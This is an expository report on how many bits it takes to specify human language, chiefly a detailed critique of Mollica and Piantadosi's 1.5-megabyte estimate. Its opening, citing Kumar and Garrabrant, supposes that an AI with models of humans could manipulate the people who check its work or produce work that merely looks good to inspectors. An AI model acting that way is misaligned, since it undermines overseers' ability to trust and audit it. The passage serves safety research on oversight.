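# How many bits it takes to specify human language, innate cognition, culture and values

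## What it means to measure human knowledge in bits

Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have tried to measure how much information it takes to make humans what they are. Psychologists have estimated how much an adult remembers, cognitive scientists how much a child must learn to master a language, and biologists how much the genome can determine before birth. Others ask whether human values have a short description. The estimates are usually given in bits. One is about 12.5 million bits for a language, and another is about a billion bits for an adult's memory. Whether such estimates are comparable depends on what each researcher counted and assumed.

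The question has practical consequences for AI safety, where Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged researchers to put more effort into AI designs that contain no model of human preferences, judgement or psychology. Such a system would be less able to manipulate the people who check its work. It would also be easier to audit, because if it had never learned what people approve of, work that looked good to inspectors would be better evidence that the work was good. The two researchers mentioned theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as tasks that do not depend on people, and thought that AI trained in a virtual world would be less likely to acquire a model of humans than AI that learns from human text and video.

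Suppose someone builds a very able reasoner and gives it physics, chemistry and mathematics, but nothing about people. Whether it could still work out what people are like is partly a question of counting bits. If English contains millions of bits that don't follow from physics, the reasoner can get them only from its evidence.

### Bits and entropy

The modern way of measuring information comes from Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. For the engineering problem, the number of possible messages mattered and their meaning did not. He used the logarithm of that number as the measure because logarithms make sizes add up. Two punched cards have the square of the number of states that one card has, but the logarithm is only twice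 as large, which matches the intuition that two cards hold twice as much.

When information is measured with base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A relay, which is either open or closed, can hold one bit, and N relays can hold N bits because together they have 2^N states. Eight bits make a byte, and 8 million bits make a megabyte.

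Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and entropy takes care of that. It is the average number of bits needed to remove a given uncertainty:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Imagine a traveller who hears a voice through the wall of a train compartment and knows that the speaker is using one of four languages. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The total is lower because the likeliest answer takes only one bit to convey. Telegraphers had exploited the same thing long before Shannon, who pointed out that they gave the shortest signal, a single dot, to E, the commonest letter in English.

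The information gained from evidence is the resulting drop in entropy. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, write this as H[R] − H[R|D], the uncertainty about a target R before the learner sees the data D minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the traveller now hears a sound that occurs only in the two rarest languages, two equally likely candidates remain and the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 1, a gain of 0.75 bits.

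A single observation can also leave someone less certain than before. If a traveller is 99 per cent sure that a language is French, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, but hearing a word that makes French and Occitan equally likely raises it to 1 bit. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a similar example and shows that the information gain is never negative when averaged over all the data that might have turned up. This average is the mutual information between data and target, or the number of bits that one carries, on average, about the other.

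Mutual information has little to do with the size of the data. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whom Grünwald and Vitányi quote, gave the example of a map. A map gives a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface. The microstructure of its paper and ink would take vastly more bits to record, but it has no relation to the microstructure of the land. Similarly, a library of technical data can run to many terabytes and still contain few bits of information about people.

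### Description length

Entropy is defined for a set of alternatives, each with a probability. This works for telegrams, but it is much less clear what entropy would mean for a single novel or for the English language, since nobody knows the set of possible novels or how likely each one was. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that needs no such set. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops.

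The measure separates things that only look complicated from things that are. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the digits of π as an example. The digits look random and go on forever, but a short program produces them, so they contain only a few bits of information. By contrast, almost certainly no program much shorter than a record of ten thousand fair coin tosses can print that record, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

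Description length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant matters less as the object grows, but for a small object it can dominate the total, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi call an exact figure for one object not very meaningful. In addition, no procedure can compute the description length of an arbitrary object. Compressing the object with a program such as gzip gives an upper bound, equal to the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, but there is in general no way to learn how far the true figure lies below that bound.

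If a known random process generates the objects, its entropy is roughly their average description length. For a single object, entropy and description length can differ completely, as the case of English will show.

### Computing adds no information

A fixed body of data carries a fixed number of bits about any target. Sorting the data, summarising them or even training an enormous neural network on them can lose some of that information or make it easier to use, but cannot, on average, add to it. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

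A version of the rule also holds for single objects. A program can increase the information that one string carries about another by at most the program's own description length, up to a constant. Random guessing hardly helps, since the chance of gaining d bits by luck shrinks in proportion to 2^−d. The allowance for the program's length is small, but it matters for AI because people write the programs. A developer who builds a fact about human beings into a learning algorithm has supplied those bits, just as if the fact had been in the training data.

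This limits what the reasoner that knows only technical subjects can infer about people, and faster hardware does not raise the limit. The limit is above zero because, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, even tasks that seem independent of people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. A request to design a transit system is directly about people. Abstract puzzles contain information about whoever devised them, and more if the designer tuned them to stand in for some human problem. How much tasks reveal in this way is an empirical question, and Kumar and Garrabrant give no figure.

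Conversely, and in the machine's favour, a fact that follows from what a reasoner already knows requires no new bits, however long the derivation takes. For example, to a person who has not calculated the millionth decimal digit of π, all ten digits look equally likely, which amounts to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty. But the definition of π already determines the digit, so the person lacks only computing time, and an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty.

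A count of bits covers what a reasoner must learn from evidence, and leaves out what it could work out for itself, however long that would take. A reasoner may therefore have enough information to determine an answer and never find it, because the search is too long. An estimate will also overstate what a reasoner needs to be told if it treats as open a question that physics or biology already settles. Mollica and Piantadosi count what a relatively unbiased learner would have to store, meaning one who starts out treating the alternatives as about equally likely. That is sensible for a human child, but something that had already worked out a good deal of human biology might need less, depending on which facts about people it could derive.

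### Capacity, content, performance and shared knowledge

People often use "how much a brain knows" for four different quantities.

Capacity is the most information a medium could hold. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which can carry 5 bits. At n symbols per second its capacity is 5n bits per second, but the actual rate depends on the source and can be lower. Mollica and Piantadosi report two old upper bounds on the brain's memory, 10^13 bits from the number of synapses in the cortex and 10^20 bits from the number of nerve impulses in a lifetime. These differ by a factor of ten million, which suggests how loose such bounds can be.

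Content is the amount of information a medium actually holds. A new hard disk and a full one have the same capacity but different content. Nobody can directly read out a brain's content, so researchers estimate an upper bound from its capacity or a lower bound from what people can do.

People's performance on a task can be used to estimate how much information that performance requires. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated this quantity at around 10^9 bits for human memory. His estimate is four orders of magnitude below the synapse figure, but the two are compatible because the synapse figure refers to what the tissue might store, while his refers to the minimum needed to account for people's scores on memory tests.

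A test score can greatly understate how much information somebody has stored. Suppose a student takes a long true/false test on which both answers are equally likely. She memorises half the answers, guesses the rest and scores 75 per cent. She has stored half a bit per question, but the most efficient possible code would need only about 0.19 bits per question (1 minus the entropy of a 75/25 split) to achieve the same average score. From the score alone, an examiner can therefore conclude only that she has stored at least 0.19 bits per question.

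Adding up what each member of a group knows counts shared knowledge more than once. Two neighbours who speak English, for example, know largely the same words. The knowledge common to all members is roughly what a newcomer must learn to join in. The group's combined knowledge is much larger, since it includes each person's trade and private memories. An estimate of the size of a culture could refer to either quantity.

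### English among seven thousand languages

Specifying English takes about 13 bits if the recipient already has a complete description of every language in use today. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 such languages, though the number is constantly changing. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), which draws on Ethnologue's 2026 edition, also gives over 7,000, including some that no longer have first-language speakers but that a community still identifies with. The base-2 logarithm of 7,164 is 12.8 (calculated here, not a published figure), so 13 yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, are enough to identify any one language.

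Knowing how many people speak each language reduces the number of bits further. Ethnologue reports that 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population. If those 23 divided half the probability evenly, identifying any one of them as the language of a randomly chosen person would take about 5.5 bits. English would take fewer because it is one of the largest.

Without the descriptions, "number 1,873 on the list" is useless to a reasoner that has never met English or any other human language. It needs the sounds, the words and their meanings, which Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess puts at the 12.5 million bits mentioned earlier. The 13-bit figure is so much smaller because it leaves out the bits in the catalogue, which would be about 11 gigabytes if every language were about as large as English, and rather less after allowing for what languages have in common. Grünwald and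 Vitányi illustrate the general point with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, though each message may be as complex as one likes. They object on the same grounds to measuring an animal by its place in a list of all living forms, which gives a ridiculously low figure, around 100 bits by their reckoning.

Conditional description length handles this. It is the length of the shortest program that prints an object when given another object as input, without counting the length of the input. English takes 13 bits plus a small constant if the program is given the catalogue, and millions of bits if it is given nothing.

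Realistic learners fall somewhere between having the catalogue and knowing nothing. The Week's *Kids absorb 12.5 million bits of information to master a language* (2019) reports Piantadosi's view that a bilingual person is unlikely to need twice as many bits for word meanings. Many meanings are shared across languages, so a second language takes fewer bits for someone who already has a first. The 12.5 million figure also assumes prior knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi give their learner the limits of human hearing, from 20 to 20,000 hertz, and a space of possible meanings in which to place each word. A child already has these, but a machine that had learned only from technical data would have to infer them or be told. It could therefore need more bits than a child, unless it could derive a good part of English from what it already knew.

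### Lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds

Because so much depends on assumptions, careful authors give a range, and the two ends of it support different conclusions.

A lower bound supports claims that something is impossible. If a language takes at least a million bits to specify, and a data set carries a thousand bits about it, nobody will recover the language from that data set except by luck. When the remaining possibilities are equally likely, a shortfall of 30 bits leaves odds of about one in a billion of guessing the right one.

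An upper bound can show that a file is large enough to hold something. If a language takes at most 40 million bits, a file of 100 million bits has room for it. The file may still not contain the language, since its bits may describe something else, like the fibres in Kolmogorov's paper.

A best guess is good enough for comparing things of very different sizes. Mollica and Piantadosi liken their method to that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of an atomic test by dropping scraps of paper as the blast passed and seeing how far they blew. His estimate was 10,000 tons of TNT, and the true figure was 18,000. An estimate of this sort can show that one part of a language is a thousand times larger than another, but not that something is twice as large as something else. Proving that one thing will not fit inside another, such as a brain's wiring inside a genome, requires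 a lower bound on the contents that exceeds an upper bound on the container, so two best guesses with overlapping ranges are not enough.

Upper bounds are also much easier to find than lower bounds. Any compressed file, together with the program that unpacks it, gives an upper bound on the description length of its contents, and any count of synapses gives an upper bound on memory if we know how much a synapse can hold. A lower bound for a particular object requires an assumption about the alternatives, because no compressor can prove that a shorter description does not exist. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound for language holds for a learner who begins with certain possibilities open and others closed. To lower the figure, a sceptic has to argue that the learner, or the machine, starts out knowing more.

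## The estimate that a language takes 1.5 megabytes

Mollica and Piantadosi get their estimate of 12.5 million bits by adding up the information in five kinds of knowledge that an adult English speaker has, which are phonemes (distinct speech sounds), wordforms, word meanings, word frequencies and syntax. For each kind, they estimate how much learning reduces a learner's uncertainty, giving a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound.

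| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Wordforms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| **Total** | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |
| Total per day | 121 | 1,900 | 6,204 |

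The best guess comes to 1.56 megabytes, the lower bound to about 0.1 and the upper bound to about 5.1. Word meanings supply 96 per cent of the best guess, and the other four levels together would fit in about 60 kilobytes. A mistake outside the meanings therefore hardly affects the best guess, even if it is large for its own row. The lower bound is more sensitive, because meanings supply only 70 per cent of it. (Where "calculated here" follows a figure, it is arithmetic on the published inputs and not the authors' own.)

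The estimate uses English only. According to the news site ZME Science, Mollica had expected a much larger total and thinks the numbers are broad enough that they might apply to other languages.

The daily rates divide each total by 18 years of 365 days. On the best guess, a child learns about six words a day, and at 300 bits a word the meanings alone account for nearly all of the 1,900 bits. To show how demanding even the lower bound is, the paper prints a string of 120 binary digits and asks the reader to imagine a child memorising that much every day, perfectly and for life. In the usual eight-bit code for letters, the string spells "hiddenaccordion", and "accordion" is also the word the paper uses to explain its treatment of meaning. The string also illustrates how much the count depends on what the receiver already knows. Someone who knew only the alphabet would need about 70 bits to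 receive the fifteen letters, at 4.7 bits each, while someone with a vocabulary of 40,000 words would need only about 31 to pick out the two words (calculated here).

### Speech sounds

Listeners tell phonemes apart by acoustic cues. One is voice onset time, the delay between the release of the lips or tongue and the start of vocal cord vibration, which distinguishes "b" from "p". Another is the central frequency of the hiss in sounds such as "f" and "s". The main cues for vowels are the first two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract.

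Mollica and Piantadosi assume that the learner starts out not knowing where the sounds of English lie along each cue. Every value between the limits of perception, A and B, is equally likely, so the entropy is log₂(B − A). For voice onset time they set the limits at −200 and 200 milliseconds, which gives log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. They model the speaker's knowledge of a sound after learning as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whose entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). They take σ from a 2016 study of phonetic perception by Kronrod, Coppess and Feldman. Measuring in seconds instead of milliseconds would change each entropy but not the difference between them.

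The difference is 5 bits for the voice onset time of voiced consonants such as "b", which corresponds to a σ of roughly 3 milliseconds (calculated here). It is 3 bits for voiceless consonants such as "p", 3 bits for the hiss and 15 bits for the two formants of a vowel together. Listeners also need other cues for consonants, so the estimate uses three cues of 5 bits for each consonant. Each consonant or vowel therefore takes 15 bits, and 50 phonemes take 750 bits. The lower and upper bounds are half and double this total.

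This estimate is generous in places, because 5 bits is the highest of the three consonant figures and English is usually counted as having closer to 44 phonemes than 50. But even if the true figure were ten times larger, the total would rise by only about 0.05%.

### The forms of words

The next three rows of the table depend on how many words a person knows, which depends on what counts as a word. Estimates of the number of wordforms children acquire run from 20,000 to 80,000. If "dog" and "dogs" count as one word, typical college students know 12,000 to 17,000 words, though another study found more than twice that. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that an average adult understands 25,000 idioms, which vocabulary studies generally leave out. Mollica and Piantadosi settle on 40,000 words and idioms, about the sum of Jackendoff's idioms and the 12,000 to 17,000 words that college students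 know.

The best guess is 312 bits per vocabulary entry (10 for its form, 300 for its meaning and 2 for its frequency), so the total is almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary. It would be 5.3 million bits with 17,000 entries and about 25 million with 80,000 (calculated for this report).

To estimate how many bits a learner needs to store a word's form, Mollica and Piantadosi use its surprisal, which is log₂(1/p) for a word to which a model gives probability p. A word made of common sounds in a common sequence has a low surprisal, so it takes fewer bits to remember. They trained four simple models on words from the lexical database CELEX. The 1-phone model uses only how common each phoneme is, and the average word has a surprisal of 43 bits under it. The 2-phone model also uses the preceding phoneme, which lowers the average to 33 bits. The average is 24 bits with two preceding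 phonemes and 16 with three. Because it was falling so steeply, they took 16 bits per word as their upper bound, guessed 10 as the most likely value and set the lower bound at 5. They report that the average word in the database has about 7.5 phonemes, so 10 bits is slightly over one bit per phoneme.

But the average surprisal cannot keep falling like that. Even a model that had memorised the entire lexicon could do no better on average than to give each of the 40,000 words a probability of 1/40,000, which is a surprisal of 15.3 bits. It could lower the surprisal of some words only by raising that of others, and the average over all 40,000 would never be below 15.3. So the trend has to flatten out almost immediately after 16, and no model of this type could reach an average of 10 (calculated here).

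The figure of 10 bits a word can still be defended in a different way. A code of this kind sends the words as a list, and some of its bits specify the order of the list, which has nothing to do with English. Forty thousand words can be arranged in 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × ... × 1) orders, and specifying one of them takes log₂(40,000!) = 553,809 bits, or 13.8 bits a word. If a learner needs the words but not their order, these bits can be subtracted. That reduces the 3-phone model's 24 bits a word to 10.2, which is almost exactly the paper's best guess, so its total of 400,000 bits is defensible, although the reason it gives is not. It reduces the 4-phone model's 16 bits to about 2, which is below the paper's lower bound and would take some 114,000 bits off the lower total (calculated here).

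That last saving is probably illusory, because it leaves out the bits needed to specify the model. Mollica and Piantadosi argue in a footnote that these can be neglected because they should be far fewer than the bits in the lexicon. This is surely true of the 1-phone model, which consists of about fifty numbers. But a 4-phone model has to record which phonemes follow which groups of three, and 50 phonemes can form 6.25 million sequences of four. If only 20,000 of those occurred in English words and each took 10 bits to record, the model would take 200,000 bits. Some of the apparent saving from 43 bits a word to 16 therefore comes from moving information about the words into the model. Using the 1-phone model and subtracting the bits for the order avoids the problem and leaves about 29 bits a word. The forms then take 1.2 million bits, and the best total rises by 6 per cent (calculated here).

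### Meanings as regions in a space

Nobody has a settled theory of what a word's meaning consists of, as Mollica and Piantadosi admit. They avoid the problem by treating meanings as regions in a space. Words with similar meanings lie close together in it, and each dimension is one way meanings can differ. A child who learns "accordion" finds out roughly which region the word covers, though she may remain unsure whether it includes concertinas.

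Before learning, the word could mean anything, which is modeled as a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the entire space, with standard deviation R in every dimension. After learning, the distribution is much narrower, with standard deviation r. The information in the meaning is the drop in entropy from the first distribution to the second.

They estimated R and r from WordNet, a database that links English words by their relations of meaning, using 10,000 random nouns. They took R to be either the distance from a noun to the farthest word or the median distance, and r to be the distance to the nearest, 10th nearest or 100th nearest neighbour. Under all six combinations, the likely values lay between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, and they chose 1. Earlier work had estimated the number of dimensions at between 100 and 500. They chose 300, following Landauer and Dumais, who worked out the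 positions of words from the texts in which the words occur. Each meaning therefore takes 300 bits, and 40,000 meanings take 12 million. The upper bound uses 2 bits and 500 dimensions, for 40 million.

The formula contains a mistake. The entropy of a normal distribution in N independent dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, is (N/2) log₂(2πeσ²). When the learner goes from R to r, everything cancels except the standard deviations:

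(N/2) log₂(R²/r²) = N log₂(R/r)

The paper prints (N/2) log(R/r), half as much, because it leaves out the square on σ. Its formula for phonemes includes the square. If r is half of R, the learner has halved the range of possibilities along each dimension and so gains exactly 1 bit per dimension, but the printed formula gives half a bit.

The printed formula would be correct if R and r were variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. But Mollica and Piantadosi describe them as standard deviations and estimate them from distances. With the square restored, the WordNet figures become 1 to 4 bits per dimension. The best guess for meanings doubles to 24 million bits, which raises the total to 24.5 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes. The upper total becomes 80.8 million bits, or about 10 megabytes, and the lower bound doesn't change because it doesn't use this formula (calculated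 here). No other error in the paper changes the total by nearly as much. The corrected total no longer fits the 1.5 megabytes in the title or the comparison with a floppy disk, but Mollica and Piantadosi claim only the order of magnitude, and they excuse an error of a factor of two by Fermi.

The formula's assumptions matter more than the factor of two. The bits per dimension come from WordNet, a network of links with no dimensions of its own, and the number of dimensions comes from models of text. Multiplying the two figures therefore assumes that learning a word narrows its meaning about equally in all 300 dimensions. It seems likelier that the meaning of "accordion" is precise in some dimensions (it is an instrument, it has bellows) and almost unspecified in many others.

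The estimate also counts the bits for each word's meaning as if the learner started afresh. A child who knows "sparrow" and "robin" and hears an adult call a small brown bird in a hedge a "wren" already has a fairly good idea of where in the space its meaning lies. For syntax, the paper adds up only sentences that share almost no structure, to avoid counting the same knowledge twice. It makes no similar correction for meanings, which pushes the total up. However, as the paper acknowledges, a word may be much more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, which would make the total too low. Each extra bit per dimension would add 12 million bits.

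A meaning of 300 bits picks out one possibility among 2^300, or about 10^90, while telling 40,000 known meanings apart takes only 15.3 bits. The best guess therefore assumes that a child, before hearing a word, has about 10^90 equally likely meanings to choose from. The paper describes its estimates as theory-neutral, but this is a strong assumption about children. If children already divide the world into objects, animals, actions and so on before they learn language, they have far fewer possibilities to rule out, and the figure for meanings could be several times lower even if the adult ends up knowing the same things.

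### Who pays for the dimensions

Denny Vrandečić, a computer scientist who helped to found Wikidata, responded to the paper in *How much information is in a language?*, saying he loved it and disagreed with it entirely. One of his objections is that the 12 million bits are coordinates, which are useless to anyone who doesn't know what the axes are. If one dimension distinguishes female from male and another adult from child, a learner can store "girl" in two bits, but only if she already has the notions of sex and age, and the estimate contains no bits for these. Vrandečić supposes the paper assumes that the dimensions are in the brain before language. He also doubts that everything a language can express fits into such a simple space.

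How much this would add depends on how hard a dimension is to describe. If each dimension took as many bits as a word meaning, all 300 would take 90,000 bits, less than 1 per cent of the total. To double the number of bits needed for meanings, each dimension would have to take 40,000 bits, which is 5 kilobytes, or around 800 words of plain text (calculated here). For a child, the lower figure may well be too high, since her senses and her brain supply "sweet" and "loud" and perhaps "alive" without anybody having to describe them. A machine that had read only technical material would need no description of some dimensions, such as size, but 800 words does not seem a lot for explaining to it what makes a remark rude.

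However, coordinates may not be the shortest way to convey a meaning. Someone who already has a good vocabulary can learn a new word from a definition. A definition of ten words, each chosen from 40,000, takes at most 153 bits (calculated here), about half the 300 in the best guess. "Bachelor" needs only two or three words. The most basic words still have to connect to something other than words, and dictionaries leave out much of what people know about things. But if most of the 40,000 entries can be defined from a smaller core, 12 million bits is too many.

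### The lower bound from matching words to meanings

For their lower bound on word meanings, Mollica and Piantadosi drop the space and assume that children are born with all 40,000 concepts, a position they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They also assume that every word goes with a different concept, so the child has to learn only which word goes with which concept.

Three words can be matched to three concepts in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, because there are three choices for the first word, two for the second and one for the last. Finding the right way takes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. For 40,000 words and 40,000 concepts there are 40,000! ways, and finding the right one takes 553,809 bits, the same as specifying the order of a list of 40,000 items. This averages 13.8 bits a word. The first word that an adult teaches the child conveys 15.3 bits, since it picks one concept out of 40,000, and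 each later word conveys less because fewer concepts remain.

Mollica and Piantadosi find it surprising that this estimate is of a similar order of magnitude to their best guess, but it is about 22 times smaller, a wide gap even for a Fermi estimate. The whole gap comes from what the learner is assumed to start with, which is a finished list of concepts in the smaller estimate and an almost unlimited space of possible concepts in their best guess.

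Vrandečić's other main objection is to the innate list. He accepts that "mother", "water", "red" and "sweet" may name things that a child has in mind before she has words for them, but thinks that many meanings would not exist without language, because people need language to construct the meaning before a word can attach to it. "Mortgage" and "Tuesday" are good candidates for words with such meanings.

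He is probably right, but the figure still holds as a lower bound. A child who has to build a concept needs at least as much information as one who only has to find it on a list, so if many concepts are not innate, the true number is higher than 553,809 bits. The bound also holds if the list is longer than the vocabulary. A child born with a million concepts, of which English names 40,000, would need about 796,000 bits, or about 44% more (calculated here). These calculations don't address whether a genome has room for even 40,000 concepts.

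The figure could be lower for a learner who has hints. Anyone who knows the parts of "blackbird" or "teacher" can partly guess what the word means, and the same is true of many idioms. If a learner could work out a quarter of the entries this way, she would have 30,000 left to match, which takes about 403,000 bits (calculated here). A reasoner that could predict from general principles which concepts get which words would need even fewer bits. But beyond a few tendencies, such as short forms for common words, it's hard to see what those principles would be, since nothing about an accordion makes "accordion" the right sound for it.

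### How common each word is

People have a sense of how common words are, and word frequency affects how they process language. To measure how fine that sense is, Mollica and Piantadosi recruited 251 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each of them to pick the more frequent word in 190 pairs. They left out the rarest 30 per cent of words and the most common 1 per cent, and sorted the rest by frequency into 20 bins. Participants chose correctly 76.6 per cent of the time.

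The paper converts this score into bits by assuming that people sort words into M levels of frequency and make an error when both words of a pair fall into the same level, which happens with probability 1/M for two random words. Setting 1/M equal to the error rate, 0.234, gives M of about 4. Four levels take 2 bits a word, or 80,000 bits for the vocabulary. The lower and upper bounds assume two and eight levels.

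However, someone who can't tell two words apart still has to choose one, and will be right half the time. The error rate should then be 1/(2M), which gives M of about 2.1. That is 1.1 bits a word, or about 44,000 bits for all the words, just above the paper's lower bound. The 1.5-megabyte total falls by 0.3 per cent (calculated here).

There is still some evidence for four levels. When the authors plotted accuracy for each bin against all the others, they found that participants could not distinguish a bin from roughly its five nearest neighbours, and 20 bins divided by 5 gives 4. If people had only two levels, the band of confusion should have been about twice as wide. People probably don't have separate levels at all, but a graded, noisy impression of frequency that no single M describes well. The authors regard their figure as conservative because they marked answers against word frequencies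 in the SUBTLEX database, while each participant has heard a somewhat different sample of English. Leaving out the extremes will also have lowered the score, since it removed some of the easiest comparisons. In any case, the possible error is small. Storing the exact frequency order of all 40,000 words, one of 40,000! possible orders, would take 553,809 bits and raise the best total by less than 4 per cent.

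### Syntax

Because linguists disagree about what grammatical knowledge consists of, Mollica and Piantadosi look for a measure that does not depend on any particular theory. They note that ordinary speakers can tell how the words of a sentence group together. In "Bill met John", the last two words form a unit, and in "Jill's sister cried", the first two do. If every grouping joins two parts, a three-word sentence can group in only these two ways, so knowing the right one is 1 bit of information.

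For longer sentences the number of groupings is a Catalan number, from a well-known sequence in combinatorics. A sentence of l words has C(l−1) possible groupings, where

C(n) = (2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!)

Four words can group in 5 ways, six words in 42 and eleven words in 16,796. The learner starts out treating all the groupings as equally likely and ends up certain of one, so the information in one sentence is the logarithm of the number of groupings.

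Adding up bits over many sentences works only if the sentences share almost no structure. The estimate therefore uses 111 examples meant to span the interesting phenomena of English. They come from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, and Sprouse and Almeida (2012) had studied them in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*. The groupings in these sentences add up to 697 bits. The lower bound of 134 bits assumes that only half the words in each sentence belong to independent structure, and the upper bound of 1,394 bits assumes that linguists could find twice as many such sentences.

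The total of 697 bits for all 111 sentences may be in the wrong unit. The preprint, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, gives 9.7 bits for the eleven-word sentence, which is the natural logarithm of 16,796. The base-2 logarithm, which gives bits, is 14.0, and the published paper has the corrected figure of 14. The total is 697 in both versions. Either Mollica and Piantadosi had always computed the total in base 2 and made the mistake only in the example, or they corrected the example and did not correct the total.

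The syntax total of 697 averages 6.3 per sentence over the 111 textbook sentences. If that is in bits, the sentences average between six and seven words, and if it is in natural units, they average a little over eight (calculated here). Both lengths are plausible for a syntax textbook. Counting the words in the sentences would show which unit was used, and the paper's public code might too. If the figure is in natural units, syntax takes about 1,006 bits instead of 697, and the estimate for the whole language rises by one part in 40,000.

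The same slip with the logarithm's base would matter much more in the WordNet calculation. The paper mostly prints "log" without a base. If the WordNet calculation used natural logarithms, each dimension would hold 44 per cent more bits than reported, and the total of 12 million would grow by 5.3 million even before the factor of two (calculated here). The published text gives no particular reason to think that this happened.

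Linguists have argued for decades over whether children could learn syntax or must be born with much of it, and some who favour innateness describe what remains to be learned as a few dozen yes-or-no settings. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all of syntax takes 697 bits, less than three word meanings, so a child who learned it in five years would need to learn one bit every two or three days. They think the debate has centred on the wrong part of language, and that if any knowledge specific to language is innate, it most likely helps with learning meanings. They add that 697 bits still allow about 10^210 possible systems, so the child has many to rule out.

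The comparison still holds after every correction above, since even the lower bound for meanings is about 400 times the upper bound for syntax. But it depends on what counts as syntax. The 697 bits cover only how words group together in 111 sentences. They leave out which words are nouns and which are verbs, and facts such as that "devour" needs an object and "dine" can't take one. English speakers know facts like these about every word in their vocabulary. If each of the 40,000 entries had only 3 bits of grammatical information that its meaning did not already supply, that would be 120,000 bits, more than 170 times the syntax estimate (calculated here). These bits could be counted as part of the lexicon or as syntax. They would add only 1 per cent to the total, but counting them as syntax would change the claim that syntax is tiny.

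Someone could also know the groupings of 111 sentences without knowing English grammar. The paper argues that these sentences stand in for all the structures there are, but a learner needs a rule system that extends to sentences outside the sample, and the number of bits that system takes has to be calculated separately.

### Knowledge that the five levels leave out

Mollica and Piantadosi list several kinds of linguistic knowledge that they did not try to measure, including pragmatics (how people get from what a speaker literally says to what she means), how sentences connect into a discourse, the melody and stress of speech, and what a listener knows about the accents and habits of particular speakers. In most of these cases they had no well-defined space of alternatives, so they could not compute an entropy. The count also leaves out spelling, although any literate adult knows thousands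 of irregular spellings.

These omissions all make the estimate too low. Some of the omitted knowledge is also what a reasoner without knowledge of people would most need to learn. Pragmatics, for instance, depends on guessing what other people know and want, so a reasoner could have all 12.5 million bits and still take "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about its abilities.

Word predictability may be the largest omission. Fluent speakers know which words tend to go together, for example that tea is strong and not powerful. If each of the 40,000 words had ten habitual partners that nobody could guess from its meaning, and picking each partner out of the vocabulary took 15.3 bits, the pairings would add about 6 million bits, or about half of the entire best guess (calculated here). The ten is only an illustration, and the calculation treats each pairing as a separate fact. The paper raises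 a concern about that assumption, using the example of "Mary walks" and "John walks". Somebody who knows that one of these is likely hardly needs to learn the other, and may be able to work out both from what the words mean. The true figure depends on how much of the next word a speaker can predict from grammar and meaning alone. The paper leaves this to further research.

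## Sizing a language from grammars, text compression and language models

The estimate of 12.5 million bits (1.5 megabytes) for the whole of English adds up what a speaker knows level by level. One can also estimate the size of a language from the length of a written grammar, how far English text can be compressed, or the file size of a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. None of these methods has produced a better estimate for the whole of English, but they give a more solid figure for syntax and some upper limits on the rest.

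### Grammars as sets of switches

Linguists in the nativist tradition of Noam Chomsky think that children are born with a Universal Grammar, a set of principles that all human languages share. Some of them think a child then only has to learn the few dozen yes-or-no settings mentioned earlier, called parameters. One parameter determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Thirty parameters take 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion grammars.

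The figure is so small because the parameters only select among options that the innate system already defines, just as 13 bits are enough to pick English out of a complete catalogue of languages. If the nativists are right, a child gets that system from the genome. A reasoner without human genes would need a description of it, and the 30 bits don't include the length of that description.

### Grammar length plus data length

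The method of minimum description length (MDL) charges for the rules as well. A learner who has heard some sentences picks the grammar that makes this total smallest:

L(grammar) + L(sentences, given the grammar)

A vague grammar is short, but it allows so many possibilities that each sentence takes more bits to specify than it would under a longer, more detailed grammar. *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010) compares the detailed grammar to an energy-efficient appliance, which costs more to buy but saves a little money with every use.

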